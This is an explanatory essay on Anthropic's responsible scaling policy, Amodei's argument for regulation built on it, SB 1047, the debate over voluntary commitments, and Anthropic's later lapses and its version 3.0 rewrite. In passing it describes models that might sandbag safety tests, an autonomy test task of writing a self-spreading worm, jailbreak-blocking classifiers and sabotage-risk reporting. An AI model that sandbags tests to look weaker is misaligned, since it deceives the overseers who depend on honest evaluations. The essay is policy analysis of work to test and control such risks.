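# Amodei's Defense of Responsible Scaling Policies as a Prototype for Regulation

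## What is a responsible scaling policy?

In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, what part government should play in keeping AI safe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei agreed with the objection that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He argued that a law should build on the same ideas as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the rules the company had already imposed on itself.

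A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published set of rules that ties the safeguards on an AI model to the dangerous abilities the model shows. "Scaling" means making models more capable, either by training them with more computing power or by improving the methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first RSP in September 2023. The policy deals only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's other rules cover misinformation, bias and ordinary abuse.

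On the podcast, Amodei was describing version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which had taken effect on 15 October. Anthropic has since revised the policy repeatedly, and in the February 2026 rewrite it dropped the implied promise to pause.

### Dangers that have not arrived yet

Amodei thought that the models of 2024 could not cause a catastrophe, and that perhaps no model ever would. But models were improving so fast that waiting for proof seemed reckless to him. About a year earlier, he had told the US Senate that serious biological risks might be two to three years away, and he still thought so. He compared such dangers to ghosts, saying that they did not exist yet, which made them hard to plan for, but were coming quickly.

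Acting too early also has a downside, because people stop listening to a company that calls a model risky when anyone who tries it can see that it is harmless. Amodei called it "actually dangerous to cry wolf", and he worried that heavy burdens on harmless models would make Anthropic lose its place in the debate. The policy is meant to avoid this by keeping the burdens light until tests give a reason for heavier ones.

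Amodei had two classes of danger in mind. One is catastrophic misuse, above all with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. He argues that people with the skill to kill on a large scale have rarely wanted to, partly because someone with a doctorate and a good job has a lot to lose. A model that gave anyone the skill would break that correlation. In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the number of people able to do such things might rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. He gave no method for these figures, so they are best read as an illustration.

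The other class is model autonomy. As companies let models write whole code bases, and perhaps one day run businesses, a model may do things its makers did not want, and they may struggle to notice. Amodei thought this problem could be solved by getting better at controlling models, and he compared it to making aircraft or drugs safe.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, developed the basic scheme with the center's testing team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework.

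METR wanted a good RSP to answer five questions:

- Which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe?
- Which protections does the company need against them?
- How will it catch the warning signs in time?
- Will it pause if the protections are not ready?
- How can outsiders tell whether it is keeping its word?

Part of the appeal of RSPs was political, because people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule that stops work only when tests find something dangerous. This compromise depends on good tests, and METR admitted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to fall short and saw RSPs partly as practice for later regulation, which is close to Amodei's idea of a prototype.

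### The AI Safety Levels

Amodei devised the numbered tiers that Anthropic added to the scheme, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). They draw on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous pathogens. The middle column below follows his explanation on the podcast, and the right-hand column follows Anthropic's written policies.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
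| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Amodei's example was the chess computer Deep Blue. | None |
| ASL-2 | Sometimes gives dangerous information that a search engine would not, but too patchily to carry a weapons project through. Cannot copy itself and operate independently. This was his rating of the models of 2024. | Training to refuse harmful requests; security against opportunistic thieves |
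| ASL-3 | Makes non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, more capable of mass harm | Security against theft by non-state actors; strong barriers to misuse |
| ASL-4 | Makes an already knowledgeable state more capable, or becomes the main source of the danger; speeds up AI research to some degree | Not yet written |
| ASL-5 | Exceeds humanity at any of these tasks | Not yet written |

Amodei spoke of models as "being" ASL-2 or ASL-3, as many people do. In version 2.0 of the policy, the term officially refers to the safeguards, so that a model with one dangerous ability can get the safeguards for that ability without moving up a level in every area.

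Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined. Biosafety officials can write rules for the worst pathogens because those pathogens exist, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Amodei told Fridman that ASL-3 had been so hard to specify that he was glad of the extra time.

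Amodei also expected testing to get harder at ASL-4. At ASL-3 the threat is people misusing the model, and its makers can mostly trust their test results. An ASL-4 model might be able to "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test to look weaker than it is. Its makers would then need evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, for instance from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. All this seems a fair reason for delay, but the delay left the policy least detailed at the levels where the stakes are highest.

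### How the if-then rule works

The core of a responsible scaling policy is an if-then commitment: if a model shows a specified ability, specified safeguards must be in place before development or release continues.

Regular tests provide the early warning. Under version 2.0, Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. A model meets that standard if it shows a fourfold rise in effective compute or has had six months' worth of improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting. Effective compute has risen fourfold if the new model does as well as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, even if part of the gain came from better algorithms.

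A full assessment measures what a model could do for a capable attacker. Testers therefore use versions without the safety training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, and they give the model the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could obtain. One of the 2023 policy's sample tasks for autonomy was to write a worm, a self-spreading program, that would install a working AI agent on each badly secured machine joining a small test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the policy's warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

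Anthropic then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 had two:

- **Weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The comparison is with what the same people could manage using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.
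- **AI research.** The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or it dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year (4.2 from more hardware, times 2.8 from better algorithms, times 3 from improvements after training). "Dramatic" meant two years of such growth in one, or 35², which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

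Cyberattacks had no threshold, although Amodei included them when he described ASL-3 on the podcast. The written policy promised only to keep studying them.

Because tests happen at intervals, a model could cross a threshold between two of them. The 2023 policy included a safety buffer to prevent this. The tests were meant to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and they had to be repeated at every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of triggering them in one round could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure, on the grounds that the science of testing could not support such a precise number, and instead required informal forecasts and a reasoned case that the model was far enough below the threshold. This change probably reflects more accurately what the tests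 can measure, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

The written policy sets a stricter burden of proof than Amodei suggested. He told Fridman that "you clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous". Version 2.0 of the policy instead requires Anthropic to show that a model is *not* close to the threshold, and to act as though the model has crossed it if Anthropic can't show this.

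Crossing the weapons threshold triggers both halves of the ASL-3 Standard. The security half protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without restrictions. It must stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic. The company expected this security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The deployment half requires the model Anthropic sells to resist persistent attempts at misuse, and expert testers must confirm that it does by attacking it themselves.

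If these safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use quicker substitutes that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fail too, it must withdraw the model from use or, where the weakness is in security, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it must not train any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard is met. This is the 2024 form of the pause commitment, and it depends only on security, so training can resume even if the barriers to misuse are not in place. A footnote adds an exception. If a competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it says openly how large the overall risk is and presses the US government to act.

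### One model's path: Claude Opus 4

Amodei told Fridman he would not be surprised if a model reached ASL-3 in 2025. Claude Opus 4, released that May, was the first model launched under ASL-3 safeguards. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Anthropic had begun preparing because it expected that models in the near future might need them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

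Opus 4 did better on the weapons tests, and Anthropic applied the stricter standard because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could give real help to a would-be weapon-maker with a basic science background. It had not established that the model could give such help. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder then in charge of the policy, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

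Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes how separate AI programs began monitoring the model's inputs and outputs and blocking a narrow class of weapons-related material. The company paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", attacks that repeatedly get past the safeguards. It also had more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and because the weights are a very large file, limits on outgoing data made stealing them slower and easier to detect.

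So the if-then rule led to burdensome precautions before anyone had proved a danger. The safeguards were ready when the model was, so the case gives little evidence about how the commitment to pause would work in practice.

### Who checks compliance

In 2024 a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, oversaw the policy day to day, interpreted it where it was unclear and received anonymous reports of violations. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Kaplan to the post, succeeding another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards sufficed. As chief executive, Amodei was therefore one of the two people making the decisions he was describing to Fridman.

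Before a release, the two must share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board also has to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside firm was to review whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

The unusual part is the Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, initially including Christiano, who have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of its board. That share starts at one director of five and rises to three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Amodei told Fridman that the Trust "checked" the policy. Formally, the Trust received the reports and gave advice, but version 2.0 gave it no veto over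 a release. Its main leverage was the power to choose and remove directors, though a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

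## Why did Amodei say voluntary policies need a law behind them?

No public authority could make Anthropic keep to its policy in 2024, and Amodei did not defend this state of affairs. When Fridman asked him about regulation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave an argument for a law that runs roughly like this:

1. The RSP works inside Anthropic. It has been a "forcing function" that brought catastrophic risks into product planning and taught nearly a thousand employees to treat them as a top priority.
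2. Some companies have no such policy, and the danger from their models falls on everyone.
3. Nobody can rely on companies to keep voluntary plans when no one is watching them.
4. So there should be a uniform standard that makes every company do what most of the industry has already said it will do.

In step 3, Amodei accepts the objection that AI companies can't regulate themselves. He said he liked to think Anthropic would keep its word, but he included it in his warning that without oversight there is "no guarantee that we'll do the right thing". Examples of companies breaking their promises therefore support his case, if anything. His case would be weaker if the policy did little even at Anthropic, or if a law could not do better.

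The evidence for step 1 comes from people inside the company. Nick Joseph, a co-founder who was then Anthropic's head of training, said in *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task* (2024) that about once a week, someone on a safety team asked him when a model would reach ASL-3. The team had to have its safeguards ready by the time a model gained a certain ability, rather than by a fixed date, and late safeguards would delay a product and its revenue. Joseph thought this put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams.

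That is believable, but it shows at most that the policy works at a company that wants it to work. Joseph admitted a lot depends on staff interpreting the rules in good faith, and he thought very strict requirements would need regulation. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared the situation to corporate accounting, where the law requires an external auditor. Joseph said he too would feel more comfortable with outside assessors, but that AI had no established auditors everyone trusted.

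Step 4 is politically attractive because a company can hardly call a rule unreasonable after promising to follow it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish policies of this kind, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to the California legislature that July. But a law that requires only what companies have promised will have the same gaps as the promises. METR expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

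### Three careful companies out of five

Amodei said that for some of these dangers, it doesn't help that three companies out of five are safe if the other two are not. He called this a negative externality, the economist's term for harm to people who had no part in the decision.

To test the claim with invented numbers, suppose that five companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, that good safeguards cut this to 0.2%, and that the companies' risks are independent. If only three of the companies adopt the safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (0.98² × 0.998³), or about 4.5%.

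| Companies with safeguards | Chance of a catastrophe in a year (invented figures) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 4.5% |
| All five | 1.0% |

Taken literally, Amodei's claim is too strong, because three careful companies cut the total risk by more than half. But the two holdouts now account for almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Even if the careful companies eliminated their own risk, the total would only fall to about 4.0%.

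The assumption of independence probably makes partial adoption look better than it is. Someone refused by one company's model can try another's, so safeguards at three companies may push misuse towards the other two. The holdouts might also race ahead while the careful companies pause. If either effect doubled the holdouts' risk to 4% each, the total would be about 8.4%, not far below the figure with no safeguards, and Amodei would be nearly right.

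He also objected on commercial grounds that the lack of uniformity was unfair to companies that had put effort into their procedures. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to avoid looking irresponsible, and Amodei noted that OpenAI and Google had adopted similar policies within months. Reputational pressure is weaker on companies that don't mind looking irresponsible, and the arithmetic suggests that these companies matter most.

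### What "prototype" meant

In this part of the podcast, Amodei said only that some key ideas in a recent California bill resembled those behind Anthropic's RSP. The word "prototype" comes from his remarks at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, where he told governments that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want them to copy Anthropic's policy into law, since it was a first attempt and surely imperfect. He hoped companies would improve on each other's policies and governments would turn the best parts into a system of testing and auditing with proper oversight.

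The company used the word again in Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, shortly before the podcast came out. It urged governments to act within eighteen months and named three elements of a good law:

- Transparency. Companies would have to publish an RSP-like policy, describing their capability thresholds and safeguards in outline, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models. Someone would need a way to check that these statements were accurate.
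- Incentives for better practice. A company could satisfy a transparency rule by publishing a very weak policy, so the law should also reward policies that work. Regulators might list the dangers every policy must address and leave the details to companies, or they might set the standards themselves. They could also compare policies and hold a company to account if its own fell obviously below the best practice.
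- Simplicity and focus. The rules should be easy to understand and should impose no burden unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Anthropic wanted such a law to cover the underlying models rather than particular uses of them, because the same general-purpose model can summarise documents for one customer and, in principle, help another with a weapon.

Legislators can build a law from a prototype like this in two ways. They can copy its form, requiring every large developer to have a policy, publish it and tell the truth about it, but letting each developer decide what the policy contains. Or they can copy its content, and write into law which abilities count as dangerous, which tests to run, and which safeguards must be ready before a company continues. A company that set no threshold for biological weapons could comply with the first kind of law by saying so openly, but it would break the second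 kind.

In 2024 Anthropic leaned towards a law that set the form of companies' safety policies. It thought that the science was too young for detailed rules, and that a legislature which fixed the tests too early might lock the industry into bad ones. That worry is reasonable, since Anthropic expected to keep revising its own policy. But a law that only set the form would not be enough for the argument Amodei made on the podcast. If each company writes its own policy, there is no uniform standard, and the two holdouts can publish weak policies and leave the total risk at 4.5%. The law would therefore have to rely mostly on the second element, incentives, and Anthropic said it was "uncertain about the exact mechanism" for those.

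### Why he wanted "surgical" rules

Amodei also prefers light rules because he expects burdensome ones to turn people against regulation. He told Fridman that if a law makes companies test clearly harmless models and hire ten lawyers to fill in forms, people will conclude that the safety risks are nonsense, and after six months there will be "a durable consensus against regulation". He thought advocates of regulation did not understand this danger well enough, and he called badly designed regulation the worst enemy of people who want real accountability.

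Amodei had some sympathy with people who oppose regulation on principle. He thought some European rules, such as the data protection law GDPR, were unnecessarily burdensome and had slowed innovation, and he said he might oppose regulating AI at all if the issue were less serious. But he thought misuse and autonomy were unusual enough to justify an unusually strong response. An if-then law would suit both concerns.

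Amodei gave no example of a safety law that had produced the lasting backlash he feared. Such a backlash is plausible, but it is hard to know how much to weigh it against the opposite risk, that a law is too weak to prevent anything. Amodei also told Fridman he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of 2025, and Anthropic warned in its October post that governments that waited too long might pass knee-jerk rules that hampered progress without preventing harm.

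### The California bill

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, came closest to testing these views. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, their developers would have had to set up safety programmes before training, assess the risks before using or releasing a model, and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computer clusters to verify their customers, and created a state office, called the Frontier Model Division in Anthropic's letters, to oversee the process.

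In its July letter, signed by state policy lead Hank Dempsey, Anthropic opposed the bill as it stood but offered to support an amended version. It liked what it called the "safety core", the idea that developers should have a plan, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic was wary of this because its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch under the policy still uncovered many ambiguities.

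Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a plan, but the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any harm occurred, officials would mainly act against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan or lied about it, with an exception for imminent catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a defect in the plan contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it, but Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to refuse.

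This proposal is hard to reconcile with what Amodei later said on the podcast. Anthropic recommended deterrence partly because sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But Amodei wanted a law because, on his account, those risks endanger everyone. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no payment can reverse thousands of deaths.

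The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, including one that abolished the new division. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a second letter, this time signed by Amodei. He placed the bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted, and wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He thought that requiring companies to adopt some plan and be honest about it was a major improvement, and he expected the link to liability to make them take the science of risk more seriously.

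His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. Another state agency could now set binding requirements for auditors, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm had occurred. The bill also kept incident-reporting deadlines that he considered too short. Anthropic had asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours. He expected these burdens to be manageable if officials were sensible.

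Amodei also went a little further than the July letter. He wrote that transparency alone was not enough and that the law should add "harder incentives", such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

Other supporters of the bill were much less hesitant. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not even require a licence. Most of the industry opposed it. An August 2024 Reuters report in ThePrint listed objections from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI wanted regulation to come from the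 federal government.

Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei had written in his letter that the bill's supporters were partly to blame for the scale of the opposition, because they had underrated the problem of collateral burdens until very late. He may be partly right, but cleaner drafting would not have satisfied a company that objected to state regulation itself. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and wanted state laws as a backstop.

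On the podcast, Amodei dismissed most of the popular arguments against SB 1047 as nonsense. For example, companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone who did business there. He took the policy analyst Dean Ball more seriously. Ball studies what happens to regulations after they take effect, including how they can be badly designed or grow beyond what was intended. Amodei concluded that a law should be narrow, but Ball's concern also applies to narrow laws, which may expand later. Amodei did little to address this in August beyond urging officials to resist the "temptation to commandeer" the bill for unrelated purposes.

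### Would voluntary policies help or hinder a law?

All of this assumes that a voluntary policy makes a good law more likely. In the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic's RSP was weeks old, people concerned about AI risk were already arguing over whether such a policy might make one less likely. On 26 October, METR revised its introduction to RSPs to say that they were not a good substitute for regulation, "now or in the future", after readers worried that the original would seem to present them as one.

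Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards, argued in detail against using RSPs as a basis for law. Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether this meant one in ten or one in a thousand. Campos feared that companies would lobby for a weak version of the scheme, and that a reassuring name like "responsible scaling" would help them. He thought politicians could not tell a weak version from a strong one because nobody had quantified the details that distinguished them. He wanted the policies relabelled as voluntary safety commitments, with an explicit warning that governments should not adopt them as public policy.

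Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, saw voluntary commitments as one of the most reliable routes to regulation, because governments find it fairly easy to act when most companies have accepted a standard and a few are going ahead without it. He also thought early successes would build political influence for stricter rules later, and that asking officials to enact an RSP gave them something definite to do, unlike a general call for a pause. His plan still required governments to impose hard limits, ideally stronger than the companies' own.

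Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, would have preferred a global pause if everyone had shared his views, but because they didn't, he accepted RSPs as a compromise. He thought regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He expected politicians to treat the industry's policies as a minimum if the public wanted tough rules, and he thought the policies would be better than nothing if it didn't.

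Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea, was the most explicit about what would change his mind. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that RSPs gave regulators information about existing practice and made serious precautions look legitimate. If he thought they made regulation harder, he "would have significant reservations". He estimated that very good RSPs, properly implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, but thought this would still leave a lot of risk. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He said he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were.

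Much of this disagreement was about time. Campos expected dangerous models soon, with few chances to correct a weak first law. Defenders of RSPs replied that AI's growing economic importance would keep putting regulation back on the agenda. Some critics also thought that political attention in late 2023 was limited, and that using it on a modest proposal could crowd out a better one. The three defenders all had some tie to Anthropic or to the creation of RSPs, which is a reason to be cautious about their optimism, though each said openly that voluntary policies were not enough.

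The voluntary policies did not prevent legislation altogether, which favours their defenders on one point. By 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and these had served as a foundation for regulation in California and elsewhere, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It is much harder to tell whether the policies weakened that legislation.

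## Have companies kept to their scaling policies?

Amodei's case for a law depends on the premise that nobody can rely on companies to keep voluntary plans when no one is watching. Anthropic is a good test case because it has the oldest policy and has published a fair amount about its own lapses.

People who say Anthropic broke its policy may mean that it failed to follow a rule in force or that it rewrote a rule that was about to become inconvenient. Anthropic has mostly followed the rules in force, with one lapse I consider serious, but it has been much less reliable about keeping them unchanged.

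### Lapses under the rules in force

The clearest success is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic turned on in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP, though he is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

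The first lapses were small. When Anthropic replaced the original policy in October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the policy's sample tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
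- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was surely harmless. The weak tests matter more, because an if-then rule has no effect if the tests fail to reveal what a model can do. Anthropic dealt with the late evaluations and the unproven buffer partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. That may have been sensible, but it meant the same conduct would no longer count as a lapse.

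A much worse lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons rely on classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), these did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of flagged conversations to review. It had relied on its vendors to vet contractors, and it conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor.

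Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. That leaves 62 out of 133 million, though the safeguards are meant to stop a very rare kind of person. The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic announced ASL-3, so its main success was incomplete from the start.

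### Rules rewritten before they applied

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. Before the change, the standard did not require the company to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amended version, 2.2, extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider compromised by a state.

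Anthropic called this a minor revision. That seems to understate the change, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is one of the more plausible people to steal a model. Anthropic met a standard that it had lowered the week before, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier one.

Anthropic also only partly kept its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In 2023 Evan Hubinger had cited the promise in defence of the policy, telling a critic that Anthropic would set the conditions for halting after ASL-3 "by the time ASL-3 is reached". Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two, with more detail on the safeguards each would require. But GovAI found that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4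 standards. When Opus 4 arrived, Anthropic had therefore described some of the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but had not settled what most of those safeguards were.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Until then, Anthropic had publicly said that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment and the promise to pause that it implied.

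The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself commits to keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. The policy now only recommends that companies across the industry have security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model and, at certain thresholds, make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

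GovAI's analysts point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses its starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. These changes did not lower the protections already in place.

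To make up for the lost commitment, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to go ahead. These reports also cover unreleased models if they pose significant additional risks, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company before its release. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report.

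Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with goals of its own and showed how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground. Still, the timing makes it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic removed the threshold partly because a model had nearly reached it.

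Three smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that "doubling" referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

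### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. In its February announcement, it wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

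This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will move governments to act. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own obligations, because version 2.0 already required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold when the company was unsure. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 and considered the burden reasonable.

Anthropic's other reasons were that government action had been slow, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve even general protection against state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing, possibly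 for years, or slowing down about as much. He thought a company that did this alone would mostly help less careful competitors.

Incentives were also a problem, because the people who judge the tests have a strong reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would stop the business. I find this the most persuasive argument for the change, but it is an equally strong argument against letting the company make those judgements.

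Anthropic acknowledged that it had always expected some of the later safeguards to be beyond any single company, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argued that it had still broken them. People had relied on those commitments when deciding whether to support the company. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them "to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

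Hubinger's 2023 comments are the best public evidence for this charge. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, he maintained that he had been explaining the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Mowshowitz was not convinced, and I think most readers in 2023 would have taken the comments as a defence of a firm commitment. Hubinger now accepts that people should put less faith in RSPs, because his hopes for them depended on governments turning them into regulation.

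Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for RSPs, and he wishes the first policy had not sounded so much like a unilateral promise. He thinks a rigid rule written years in advance can force a company into a damaging decision that does little for safety. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals because staff can make plans to meet them.

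The escape clause makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic broke a promise. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 replaced this with the broader exception for competitors that went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's written policies therefore never committed it to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

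But the clause applied only when someone else was already creating the danger. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to it. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold first. Mowshowitz is right that this is a substantial change, not just a clearer statement of the old exception.

Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting its policy. It had always reserved the right to do so, and it made the change openly, before the pause commitment had forced it to stop. But it withdrew a promise that had won it trust and that senior staff had for years encouraged people to take seriously. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company to answer for having made it.

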